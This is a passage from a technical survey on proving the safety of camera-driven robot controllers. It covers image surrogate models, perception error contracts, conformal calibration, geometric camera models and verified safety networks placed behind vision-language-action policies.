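On the hill-climbing task, adding the term with λ = 0.1 cut the average error in the command, which ranges from −1 to 1, from 0.248 to 0.018. It also cut the gap between trajectories driven by the surrogate and those driven by the original images from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range. With λ = 100, the images were 3 to 11 times less accurate than without the term, and the commands were barely better than at λ = 1. At that setting, the model fits the controller rather than the camera. Even at a moderate λ, the surrogate depends on the policy's weights, so a policy update may require a new surrogate as well as a new proof.

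Geng and colleagues compared their model with an adversarial surrogate by computing robustness intervals for each. A robustness interval is the range of robustness scores that the verifier can't rule out, and a proof succeeds only if the whole interval is at or above zero. Their model's intervals were on average 1.9 to 69 times narrower, depending on the task. For the braking car, the average interval width fell from 1.83 to 0.48 metres.

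They also tried four ways of bounding the joined network without splitting the starting boxes. The time ranges below span the averages for the four tasks.

| Bounding method | Time per box | Interval width, cart-pole | Interval width, braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.07–0.13 s | 0.695 | 1.960 |
| LiRPA (forward and backward linear bounds) | 0.8–1.9 s | 0.013 | 0.624 |
| CROWN (backward linear bounds) | 53–98 s | 0.010 | 0.231 |
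| StarV (approximate star sets) | 149–894 s | 0.010 | 0.205 |

LiRPA was the practical choice because covering a whole initial set takes thousands of boxes. Interval arithmetic was faster but proved nothing about the cart-pole or the pendulum, no matter how finely the program split their initial sets.

### Splitting where the commands differ

Most of the looseness comes from the images. Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of it, on average, to the surrogate and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. For the largest boxes, the surrogate and controller account for 83% to 96%, because a wide range of states produces a wide range of images.

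Smaller boxes help, but cutting all four variables of the cart-pole in half turns one box into 16. Geng and colleagues therefore cut one variable at a time, chosen according to why the box is undecided. If the box contains both safe and unsafe starting states, no bound can settle it, so the program predicts where the boundary between them lies from 1,000 simulated runs and cuts across it. If the states are all safe or all unsafe, the bounds are too loose. The program then tries cutting each variable in half, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' commands. It cuts the variable with the largest total. The program uses simulations only to choose where to cut, so a poor prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

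The cart's velocity shows why this helps. It can't be read from a single picture, and the pole's safety hardly depends on it, but it changes where the cart appears in the following pictures. A rule based on how strongly each variable affects the current command never split the velocity range, and left 86% of the initial set undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. Splitting every variable left 21.88% undecided, and action-guided splitting left 8.18%. For the braking car, action-guided splitting still left 55.55% undecided, even with starting distances limited to 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle and starting speeds to 6 to 6.4 metres per second.

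### Light and weather as inputs

A model that generates one image per state covers only one lighting condition, so some of the gain in tightness may come from proving safety under fewer conditions. This doesn't matter in simulated tasks with a fixed appearance, but the lighting in a real workshop changes between morning and evening.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, bring back the variation with inputs that have a physical meaning, such as lighting and weather. They trained their model on simulated images with known settings. The network draws the scene from the state, then uses the settings z to rescale and shift each channel h of the picture:

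h′ = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

The state now determines the shapes in the image, and the conditions determine their appearance. This suits a change in overall brightness, but is probably less suited to glare or a shadow that moves with the sun. The analyst can now choose a range for each condition and know what the proof covers. Because the conditions may change freely at every step, the proof also covers weather that switches 20 times a second, which makes the bounds looser than necessary.

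The model for the colour version of the braking task has 29,000 parameters, against 3.86 million in the adversarial surrogate it replaces, and reproduces unseen images more faithfully. Its images are still only 32 by 32 pixels. After 550 hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, Akinwande and colleagues had decided more than 80% of the 10,000 cells, and nearly all the others had not yet been analysed. With the older greyscale surrogate, they decided every cell in 1,043 hours, including those that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Of the 3,867 cells newly proved safe, forward analysis alone settled 2,208, and working backward from the collision settled another 1,105.

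Attention also makes verification slower here. In about 10 hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network that estimates distance and 55 for an attention network of similar size. It proved only 10 for a larger attention network with 1.73 million parameters. That network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate, so an engineer who chose the network that was easiest to verify would lose accuracy.

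### From the surrogate to the real robot

All of these results are theorems about a surrogate. Under each theorem, a system whose pictures come from this network and whose motion follows these equations satisfies the requirement from every starting state in a box. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the surrogate does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Geng and colleagues ran each task from 20 starting states, once with the surrogate and once with the original images. The trajectories differed on average by 0.07% to 0.8% of the state range on three tasks and by 4.45% on the braking task. The original images came from simulators, so the difference could be larger with a physical camera.

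Suppose the distance between a gripper and a person can vary over a range of 2 metres. A gap of 4.45% is then about 9 centimetres. To conclude that the real arm keeps its 0.3-metre distance, the analyst would have to prove that the surrogate keeps at least 0.39 metres. Even that would be enough only if 9 centimetres were the largest possible gap, and 4.45% is an average. If the engineers fixed a limit in advance and all 20 runs stayed within it, they could still conclude from the formula for clean trials only that at most 14% of starting states exceed the limit, at 95% confidence.

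A worst-case argument would bound the gap step by step:

gap(t+1) ≤ L · gap(t) + e

Here e is the furthest that the surrogate's error can displace the robot in one step, and L is the largest factor by which the surrogate system can multiply the difference between two states in one step. If e is 1 millimetre, the gap after 20 steps is at most 20 millimetres for L = 1, 57 for L = 1.1, and 9 for L = 0.9. A controller that corrects deviations lowers L, which makes it much easier to transfer the proof to the real robot. The analyst can bound L because the surrogate and the equations of motion are known. But bounding e requires comparing the surrogate with the real camera in every state and condition, and there is no formula for the real camera.

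Statistics can partly fill the gap. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the difference between trajectories but leave it for future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the argument into three parts: a statistical check of the perception model, a probabilistic proof that uses it, and a statistical check in the new environment. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) calibrates error bounds for images rendered from a 3D scene. It treats whole views, not individual pixels, as the cases, which is right because neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. As with other conformal thresholds, though, the robot's movements can produce views unlike those used for calibration.

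### Images from geometry

Optics can replace some of the learning. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point at sideways offset X and depth Z appears

f · X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, the corner of a sign 0.1 metres to the side appears 50 pixels from the centre at a depth of 1 metre and 56 pixels at 0.9 metres. For every depth in between, it must appear between those positions.

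In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) build a network-like camera model from such formulas. They derive its weights from the camera's settings and the shape of a flat object, such as a stop sign, so the model needs no training. They then use it to train a neural network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a certified error bound.

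The calculation can also run in reverse, from picture to pose. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, divide the possible camera poses into boxes and use polynomial zonotopes to enclose every picture of the object that each box could produce. Given a real picture, the program discards the boxes that could not have produced it and narrows the others. The true pose must lie in the remaining boxes if no more than a set number of pixels are wrong. They tested the method on real pictures from an event camera, a sensor that detects edges reliably.

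Both methods work with black-and-white images of an object whose exact shape is known. Santa Cruz and colleagues also require the whole object to be in view, so a hand in front of the sign invalidates the guarantee. A separate safety controller could use such a method to determine how far the arm is from a marked machine. The method would not bound the commands of a VLA policy, because those also depend on the rest of the image.

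Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, model the whole picture and keep the controller in the loop. They divide a scene into objects, such as the two links of a simulated arm, and treat each as a cut-out that rotates or slides as the state changes. For one object, the colour of a pixel is

α · object + (1 − α) · background

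where α is 1 if the object covers the pixel and 0 if it doesn't, with values in between at the edges. The program bounds α and the colours as linear functions of each object's movement, combines the objects, and passes the result through the controller and the equations of motion. The bounds contain every picture that this scene model can produce, with no learned surrogate to doubt.

Bounding the picture took 4 seconds for a pendulum and 26 seconds for the two-link arm, using colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. The reachable sets grew looser over time and tended to be looser with larger images. The method requires a scene that divides into parts with simple movements. Estornell and colleagues consider it well suited to simulation and note that real-world use would need further guarantees.

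### Proofs inside a scanned scene

Engineers can also reconstruct a real place from photographs. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the place as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw an image, the software projects the blobs onto it, sorts them by depth and blends their colours.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every pixel for a continuous range of camera poses. Sorting the blobs by depth is a major obstacle, because two blobs can change order within the range. If the analysis lets each blob take several places in the order, it can count the same colour more than once. The method avoids sorting by checking, for each pair of blobs, whether one is in front of the other. This gives the same picture as sorting for a fixed camera, and tighter bounds for a moving one.

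Their program handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but only for small camera movements. In a scanned garden, they let the camera move sideways by up to 0.05 scene units in either direction. Bounding a 100-by-100-pixel image took about five minutes. The average distance between the lower and upper colour bounds was 1.10, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Sampled images differed by only 0.08, so the bounds were almost uninformative. For a scene with pine trees, splitting the range into 200 pieces instead of 100 raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes but reduced the average distance only from 0.47 to 0.41.

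These calculations bound only the images and don't include a controller. In another scene, bounding a 200-by-200-pixel image over a camera range of 0.002 units took ten minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, bounding π0.7's four current images would take more than three hours for a single control step.

### Clutter, changing light and people

None of these methods yet scales to the bench where an arm hands parts to a person. Each loose part adds six numbers for its position and orientation, so ten parts add 60. Halving the range of each number would produce about 10¹⁸ boxes, and the braking task is still mostly undecided even with only four variables. Geng and colleagues expect their model to struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. Santa Cruz and colleagues can find a known sign among other objects, but they treat those objects as a source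 of wrong pixels instead of modeling them.

Changing light is the easiest of the three problems to handle. Akinwande and colleagues cover a range of conditions, but only in a simulator, with tiny images and two state variables. Scanned scenes could in principle include variation too, because Li and colleagues allow the blobs to vary as well as the camera, but their experiments vary only the camera.

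People are harder to model, because a person bends at many joints, wears unknown clothes, and can hide objects that the policy needs to see. None of the closed-loop demonstrations includes a person. A surrogate for the bench would have to render every posture and all the clothing that the policy might respond to, and engineers would need evidence that it had left none out.

Large video models that predict camera images could generate such scenes, but the analysis would then have to propagate sets through their billions of parameters too. They are more useful for finding failures, and Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models carry over to real systems. The model need not be accurate everywhere for this purpose, because engineers can try to reproduce a suspected failure on the real robot.

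## Can perception be replaced by a bound on its error?

Engineers can avoid modelling images if they assume that the perception system's estimate of the physical state is never wrong by more than a stated amount. They verify the rest of the control loop for every error up to that amount, and justify the assumption separately. The proof then excludes the camera and the image network, which can leave a control loop small enough for existing tools to verify.

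Suppose the gripper that approaches a motionless person at max(0, d − 0.4) metres per second now gets the distance from a camera system that reports d + e, where e is the error. The gripper slows to a halt as the reported distance falls to 0.4 metres. If the system overestimates the distance by 2 centimetres, the gripper can come within 0.38 metres of the person, and at 10 centimetres it can reach the 0.3-metre limit. The loop is therefore safe if the system never overestimates by more than 10 centimetres. Underestimates only make the gripper stop early.

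### A contract between perception and control

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call such an assumption a perception contract. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every state and environment the contract covers, the real system's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the robot stays inside its envelope even if perception may return any member of M(x).

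Together, conformance and correctness prove that the real loop is safe, because the real estimates are among those the proof allowed for. In the gripper example, the calculation above proves correctness for errors of up to 10 centimetres, but someone still has to show that the camera system's errors stay within that limit. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

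Li and colleagues built a contract for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the runway. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. Using 40,000 samples with varying brightness and sun angle, they fitted a centre and a radius for M(x) so that at least 90% of the estimates would fall inside it. They then computed reachable sets with M in place of the perception system. When a set left the required corridor, their program split the starting positions and discarded the lighting conditions that produced the largest errors.

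After 12 rounds, the program had discarded some conditions and proved correctness for the rest. In one discarded condition, brightness was nearly normal but sun glare hid the key points. Eight of ten test landings in discarded conditions left the corridor, so the program had found real weaknesses.

The evidence for conformance is weaker. In 30 landings under the accepted conditions, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates fell inside M(x), leaving about 14 misses per landing. All 30 aircraft stayed in the corridor, but one left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened if the contract had held throughout. For a drone with 12 state variables, M(x) contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) points out that a guarantee about a model transfers to the physical system only if the guarantee's assumptions hold, and here the assumption of conformance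 held only most of the time.

### Verifying the loop under the worst error

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove correctness with a value function. They write the estimate as x + e and fix the controller π, so the calculation no longer searches for the best control. It looks only for the most harmful disturbance w and error e:

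H = min over w and e, of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w)

Holding the controller fixed matters because the usual calculation of a safe set chooses the best control for the true state, which a robot with imperfect perception does not know.

Lin and colleagues applied this to the taxiing aircraft, whose image network estimates its sideways position and heading. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose bounds that covered a given fraction of them. Each value function took at most two seconds to compute on one graphics processor. An aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if its errors remain within the bounds that cover 99.68% of the test errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the worst errors within them can steer it off the runway. They then varied the two steering gains and found controllers that remain safe with the 99.7% bounds.

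The 99.68% is a rate per image, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera takes ten images a second and each has an independent 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. The proof doesn't cover those runs, though most would probably still be safe, since it allows for the most harmful error within the bounds at every moment.

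The method also handles errors that grow over time. In another example, a lunar rover's position error increases by 10 centimetres per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and returns to zero when they come on. The rover's controller is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound its commands over the possible errors. This took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took another 20 seconds. They used the result to work out how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state.

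On a simpler rover task, the set-propagation tool NNV 2.0 returned unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those Lin and colleagues computed. For a second rover controller, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed many unsafe states, because random errors rarely all push the rover in the same direction. However, Lin and colleagues solve for the value function on a grid, so the practical limit of about six state variables still applies.

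### Certifying the error from geometry

Ladner and colleagues' method finds every camera pose consistent with a picture of a known flat object, and it can establish conformance without statistics. They tested it on 138 real images of a vehicle sign, using a motion-capture system to measure the true pose. The computed set contained the true pose for every image.

With basic noise removal, the set filled on average 1.17% of the six-dimensional region of possible poses. A box of that volume could still span 48% of the range in each dimension, though the actual sets may be narrower in some directions and longer in others. Each calculation took about 2.1 seconds, during which a gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels more than a metre. The controller would have to account for the robot's motion since the picture was taken, which it can measure at the joints.

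The guarantee assumes that the sign is clearly visible, that its edges always appear in the image, and that at most 1% of the pixels are wrong. Ladner and colleagues chose the 1% limit empirically, so even this proof depends partly on data. If the 138 images were independent, the formula for clean trials would give an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate.

### Calibrating the error on data

Few objects on a workbench have the exact known shape that a geometric proof requires, so engineers usually have to measure the perception error. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use conformal calibration and treat each run as a single case. They record the largest error at any sampling time in each calibration run and choose the threshold from these maxima. A 99% threshold means that a new run has at least a 99% chance of staying within it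 at every sampling time. This holds even if errors within a run depend on one another and on the state.

They also bound how far the error can grow between samples. If it is at most r at one sample, then after t seconds it is at most

r · e^(Lt) + (w/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

where L is the rate at which an existing error can grow and w is the rate at which disturbances and noise can add to it. With r = 2 centimetres, L = 1 per second and w = 5 centimetres per second, the bound after 0.1 seconds is 2.7 centimetres. Engineers can enlarge every obstacle by this amount and compute the safe set for the estimated state.

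The engineers need the true state during calibration, for example from motion capture, and must calibrate again whenever the controller changes.

Calibrating each time step separately requires far more data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) explains that the usual approach is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For a 1% failure probability over 100 steps, each step is allowed only 0.01%. A finite threshold then requires at least 9,999 calibration runs, compared with 99 when each run counts as one case.

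A single threshold can also hide where the errors occur. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that camera-based estimates become much less certain near the edge of the field of view. If a person appears there in 5% of frames, and a threshold with 99% coverage fails only in those frames, it fails in 20% of them.

Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and calibrate an error bound for each, using a search algorithm to find regions that keep the reachable sets small. The regions act like the modes of a hybrid system, so a reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into branches. The program merges similar branches to limit their number. They tested the method on a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both tests, the reachable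 sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that varied only over time.

### Errors that cluster and persist

Chakraborty and Bansal show how perception errors can cluster in the states where they do the most harm. To find the taxiing aircraft's failures, they generated an image in a flight simulator for each point on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 positions and headings, about a million images. They then used the steering command for each image in their backward calculation. The network's largest errors occurred when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and facing away from the centre, because little of the runway was in view. The aircraft also had the least room to recover in these states.

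A search like this can test a perception contract. Any state whose estimate lies outside M(x) disproves conformance, and the closed-loop calculation shows whether errors there lead to a failure. But it checks only the grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, and only in a simulator. The number of images depends on the number of state variables, not pixels, so the search is as impractical for a six-joint arm as other grid methods are.

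Errors can also last for many frames. In the controller that Lin and colleagues verified, the turning rate is

tan(−0.013 · position estimate − 0.44 · heading estimate)

with the position in metres and the heading in radians. If the heading estimate is always 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) too high, the aircraft settles 0.44 × 0.1/0.013 = 3.4 metres from the centre line. If the same error changes sign with every image, it mostly cancels out. A histogram of error sizes can't distinguish the two cases.

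Engineers can't simply multiply per-frame error probabilities, because errors in different frames may be correlated. Suppose a system that takes 30 frames a second gives a badly wrong distance in 1% of them. If the errors were independent, the chance that ten given consecutive frames were all wrong would be 10⁻²⁰. But the errors could all fall in one three-second stretch every five minutes, perhaps whenever light from a window hits the lens. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in those three seconds.

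Another option is to include the estimate's uncertainty in the state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* tests this on a simulated car that finds its position from a beacon, using measurements that get noisier with distance. When a safety filter treated the estimate as exact, the car hit an obstacle in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. When the calculation included how the estimate and its uncertainty would change, no run ended in a collision. This raised the number of state variables from three to nine. For an arm with 12 uncertain state variables, it would raise the number to 90.

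The method's guarantee is also weaker than the clean record suggests. It guarantees at least a 98.9% chance of being safe at each instant, not over a whole run, and it assumes that the errors are Gaussian and that the estimator's uncertainty values are correct.

### When the system misses a person

A system that places a person 2 centimetres too far away makes a bounded error, and a slightly larger safety distance compensates for it. If the system doesn't detect the person at all, there is no estimated position to add a margin to. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows a simulated example in which the detector misses a vehicle in bad weather.

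No finite margin covers a missed detection. If the system can miss a person half a metre from the gripper, the contract requires M(x) for that state to include the report "nobody there". A controller that receives this report must then allow for a person half a metre away, and at every other position where the system could miss someone, including right next to the gripper. The robot could therefore never move, even at an empty bench.

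Miao and colleagues use a contract in this reverse direction while a simulated car drives. Given an estimate, their software generates a set of states that could have produced it and controls the car as if the riskiest of them were true. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the learned detectors. The correction made 33 of those safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time. In the other 12, the contract did not hold because the true state was sometimes outside the generated set, and the correction can't protect against states that the set leaves out. The detectors are several years old, and newer ones would probably fail less often.

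A margin becomes possible again if engineers can bound how long the system fails to detect a person. Suppose they can show that it takes at most 0.2 seconds to detect anyone who comes within two metres. If the gripper advances at 0.5 metres per second and the person at 1.6, the gap shrinks by at most 0.42 metres before detection, and the proof can include that distance as a margin. The 0.2-second bound is hard to justify, because whatever hides a person in one frame may also hide them in the next.

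Known blind spots are easier to handle, because the software can assume that someone may be standing there, as Or's runtime check does. This doesn't help when the network fails to recognise a person in plain view, because the software doesn't treat that area as hidden.

### Where a VLA policy fits

A VLA policy need not output an estimate of the person's position. Its internal activations may encode the distance to the person, but they don't provide a number in metres that an engineer could compare with a measurement. The error e in these proofs therefore has no counterpart in the policy.

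Engineers could instead write the contract for the policy's actions, so that M(x) contains every action chunk the policy might output in state x. They would have to show that M(x) covers the policy's behaviour for every object, instruction and lighting condition in the claim. If the policy sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a single ball around both kinds of chunk could also include paths through the obstacle. The simplest contract that a policy is sure to meet is an enforced speed limit, which gives the earlier conservative calculation for the gripper and the approaching person.

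The contract fits a separate perception system much better, one which estimates the distance to people and obstacles. A safety filter uses this estimate, with a margin for its error, to decide when to override the policy. Errors in how the policy processes its own images then don't invalidate the proof. Joint sensors measure the arm's position, so the contract needs to cover only the surroundings.

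Updating the policy's weights leaves the proof about the filter intact but may invalidate an error bound calibrated on data. A new policy may hold the arm between the camera and the person more often, or move a wrist-mounted camera to viewpoints absent from the calibration data. Fixed cameras on several sides of the bench would reduce this problem, but the engineers would still have to check the error bound against the new policy's movements.

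## What is gained by verifying only a small part of the policy?

Many policies consist of a large part, which interprets the images and the instruction, and a smaller part, which computes the motion:

z = large(images, instruction)

action = small(z, other sensor readings)

Suppose an engineer knows a set Z that contains every z the large part can produce. If the small part gives a safe action for every z in Z, then the whole policy always gives safe actions, and the engineer can prove this without analyzing the large part. Today's tools can often handle the small part, so the harder problem is finding such a Z.

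Huang and colleagues estimate Z from data. Corsi and colleagues build the large part so that z cannot leave a fixed box. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou have the large model write a complete plan before the robot moves, so Z contains only that plan.

### Training an action network to have small output sets

Huang and colleagues consider a robot whose fixed camera has shifted slightly, perhaps because its mount has slipped or warmed up. The shift changes the image, so the policy may command a different movement even though the scene is the same. They want to bound how much the commanded movement can change.

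Huang and colleagues use a pretrained 18-layer network, ResNet18, as their image encoder. It turns each of two camera views into 512 numbers. A linear map compresses the resulting 1,024 numbers to the 32 that make up z. They then freeze the encoder and the map. A separate action network takes z along with eight numbers that describe the robot's state and 16 that encode the task. It outputs a chunk of ten steps with seven numbers each.

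The action network follows *VITA* (2025), a flow-matching design that starts from the image features instead of random noise, so the proof doesn't have to cover noise. Huang and colleagues use a single flow step. They also replace the smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and layer normalisation with batch normalisation, because zonotopes can represent the replacements with less error.

To estimate Z, they rendered 180 simulated states with the camera in its usual place and again with it shifted by up to 1 degree about each axis and 1 millimetre along each. They chose a box that extends 0.24 in each direction around the usual z, which should contain the shifted z in about 95% of states.

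During training, the program pushes this box through the action network as a zonotope and measures the widest range among the outputs. The loss includes that width:

loss = imitation error + λ · max(0, width − target)

The weight λ grows while the average width is above the target and shrinks when it is below. The underlying method, described in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), measures the size of a zonotope by the overall length of its generators, because computing the exact volume takes a lot of computation.

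The width term penalises real sensitivity to the camera, but it also penalises neurons that merely make the network hard to analyse. Ordinary training does not discourage such neurons, for example pairs of ReLUs that cancel each other, as in the formula that only returned x. This may explain much of the difference that Huang and colleagues found between networks trained in different ways. With set-based training, the computed width was typically 16 times the largest change that an automated search could find inside the box, compared with more than 500 times for every other training method they tried.

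In the main test, a simulated arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. Huang and colleagues drew 200 starting situations, gave each a random camera shift, and compared the commands with and without the shift at 16 stored states per start. Each start's score is the largest change in any movement command. The 199th smallest score is the conformal threshold for 99% coverage, which they call the reachable-action radius.

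| Training method | Median radius over three training runs |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 |
| Penalty for different actions on shifted images | 0.201 |
| Penalty for the worst change found by a search | 0.138 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 |

The radius is in the policy's own command units, not in centimetres. On 100 further starts, the scores stayed within the radius 99% to 100% of the time. Part of the improvement might have come from training on images from shifted cameras, so Huang and colleagues also compared two policies that both trained on such images. Set-based training still reduced the average radius from 0.171 to 0.101. Training one policy took about 14 minutes on one H200 graphics processor.

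### What the action radius leaves out

The radius of 0.111 comes from conformal calibration, not from the zonotopes, so engineers could measure such a radius for a policy of any size. The zonotope bound is typically about 2, nearly 20 times the measured radius. It also applies only when the shifted z stays inside the box at every stored state, which happened for 76% to 100% of the test starts, depending on the training run. In this design, set propagation mainly helps train a less sensitive policy, and the guarantee about that policy is statistical.

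A worst-case guarantee would require proving that no permitted camera shift can push z out of the box, which Huang and colleagues identify as the missing step. This would mean bounding every image the shifted camera could take and propagating that set through ResNet18, which brings back the problem the 32-number interface was meant to avoid.

The radius also doesn't measure whether the original action was safe. If the policy would drive the gripper into someone's hand with the camera in its usual place, a small radius means only that the policy would do nearly the same with the camera shifted.

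The test states are also fixed in advance. Two reference policies generated them, so the policy under test never acts on the consequences of its own changed commands. Suppose a shifted camera makes every chunk end 2 millimetres too far to the left. After 30 chunks the gripper could be 6 centimetres off, or the policy could notice the error in later images and correct it. The radius would be the same in both cases. To compute a tube of future states, an analyst would have to treat the radius as a disturbance and combine it with the equations of motion and a proof about the undisturbed policy, but nobody has such a proof.

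Shrinking the output sets can also make a policy less capable. When Huang and colleagues tried ten simulated tasks, set-based training lowered the success rate with the camera unshifted on six of them, and the average fell from 67% to 59%. However, the set-trained policies reached 85% success both with and without camera shifts on three tasks, while policies trained only on altered images did so on one. In this broader comparison, which used one training run per task, the radius for the bowl task was slightly larger with set-based training (0.293 against 0.250).

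The narrow interface seems essential. When Huang and colleagues applied the method directly to the 1,024 image features, the best policy succeeded in about half its attempts, and tighter targets reduced success to zero. A task that depends on fine visual detail might need more than the interface's 32 numbers. The size of the action network was less of a problem in their tests. The largest of three versions had a radius of 0.034 and the smallest had a radius of 0.105, although other settings also differed. Even the largest version is much smaller than π0.7's action expert.

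### A safety network behind a foundation model

FEARL, the design by Corsi and colleagues, fixes Z by construction. The large model's last operation is a tanh function, which keeps every number in its output (the "context") between −1 and 1. A safety network with two layers of 32 units takes the context and readings from a range scanner or position sensor, and selects the robot's action.

The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. For example, when the three forward beams of the scanner all read less than 0.2 metres, the network must not select "forward". The rule must hold for every possible context, so the network should not drive forward even if the large model misreads the image or misunderstands the instruction.

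This requirement is stricter than necessary, because it includes contexts the large model would never produce. In return, the result depends only on the safety network's weights, so developers could in principle replace the large model without repeating the verification. In practice, they may have to retrain both. In the version with a VLA model, the program trained the safety network and parts of the VLA model together, so the safety network learned to use that model's context.

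Corsi and colleagues ran tests in a simple two-dimensional playground, on a wheeled robot indoors and on a four-legged robot outdoors. They tried two large models on the indoor robot, a custom-built one and SmolVLA, which is small for a VLA model and has a backbone of about 256 million parameters. At runtime, a shield checks actions outside the certified region and replaces those that break a rule.

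| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Verification time | Success without and with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, VLA model | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, no task had any violations. Success fell most for the VLA version, by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions. Without the shield, fewer than 3% of its episodes had violations. The rules forbid many actions that would not have led to a collision, and a few forced turns may keep a robot from reaching its goal within the 500-step limit.

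### What "certified" means in FEARL

Corsi and colleagues verify the safety network with ε-ProVe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which draws random points from a box of inputs and runs the network on each. If no point breaks a rule, the program marks the box as safe. If every point does, it marks the box as unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats.

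Sampling underestimates the range of the network's outputs, whereas the methods described earlier overestimate it. A box that sampling marks as safe can therefore contain unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues bound the fraction of unsafe inputs with the same formula that applies to trials without failures, counting each random point as a trial.

For the simulated tasks, Corsi and colleagues used 3,500 points per box and aimed for at most 0.5% unsafe inputs in the certified region, with 99.99% confidence.

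In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper that shares two authors with FEARL, Corsi, Amir and colleagues used the same sampling method but considered it insufficient for absolute correctness, so they checked every box marked as safe with Marabou, a verifier that gives exact answers. Corsi and colleagues report no such check for FEARL, though it may well be feasible, since the safety network has only 64 hidden units.

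If the permitted 0.5% is a share of the whole input domain, as the paper's definition implies, it could lie entirely in the situations that the rules address. This matters because each of the five indoor rules applies only when two or three beams read less than 0.2 metres out of a possible 3, which is true in less than 1% of the sensor domain.

Corsi and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

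violation rate ≤ ρ · D · V

Here ρ is the permitted share of unsafe inputs, V is the certified share of the domain, and D measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate in any one part of the domain. If the robot visited all parts of the domain equally often, D would be 1 and the bound would be below 0.5%. But if each of the VLA version's 27 input dimensions varies over only half its range, all visits fall within 1/2²⁷ of the domain, so D is at least 134 million and the bound is far above 100%. The theorem therefore does not explain the absence of violations, though that absence is good experimental evidence.

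For rules this simple, the software could also check every action directly. Comparing 11 distances with a threshold takes almost no time and would close the 0.5% gap. The certified region saves more time when the shield is slow. In the 2024 paper, running a more complex shield at every step took 31 to 40 times as long as running the policy alone. Developers can also use the region to see, before deployment, where the shield might have to intervene.

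That earlier work gives a good reason to verify small networks. Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for a simple navigation task and examined five of the best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet for each one the verifier found inputs that would lead it to choose an unsafe action.

### From single actions to long-run safety

FEARL's rules concern one action at a time. To conclude that the robot never collides, an engineer needs a further argument about how the robot moves.

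For the indoor robot, the argument could start from the fact that one forward action takes 0.25 seconds and moves the robot at most 6.3 centimetres. If the nearest obstacle ahead is more than 20 centimetres away, the robot is still at least 13.7 centimetres from it after the step. If the obstacle is closer than 20 centimetres, the rules forbid moving forward, and turning on the spot brings the scanner no closer. The engineer can repeat this reasoning at every step and conclude that the robot never comes within 13.7 centimetres of an obstacle ahead.

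The argument fails if the obstacle can move. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.4 metres during one action, twice the distance at which the rules take effect.

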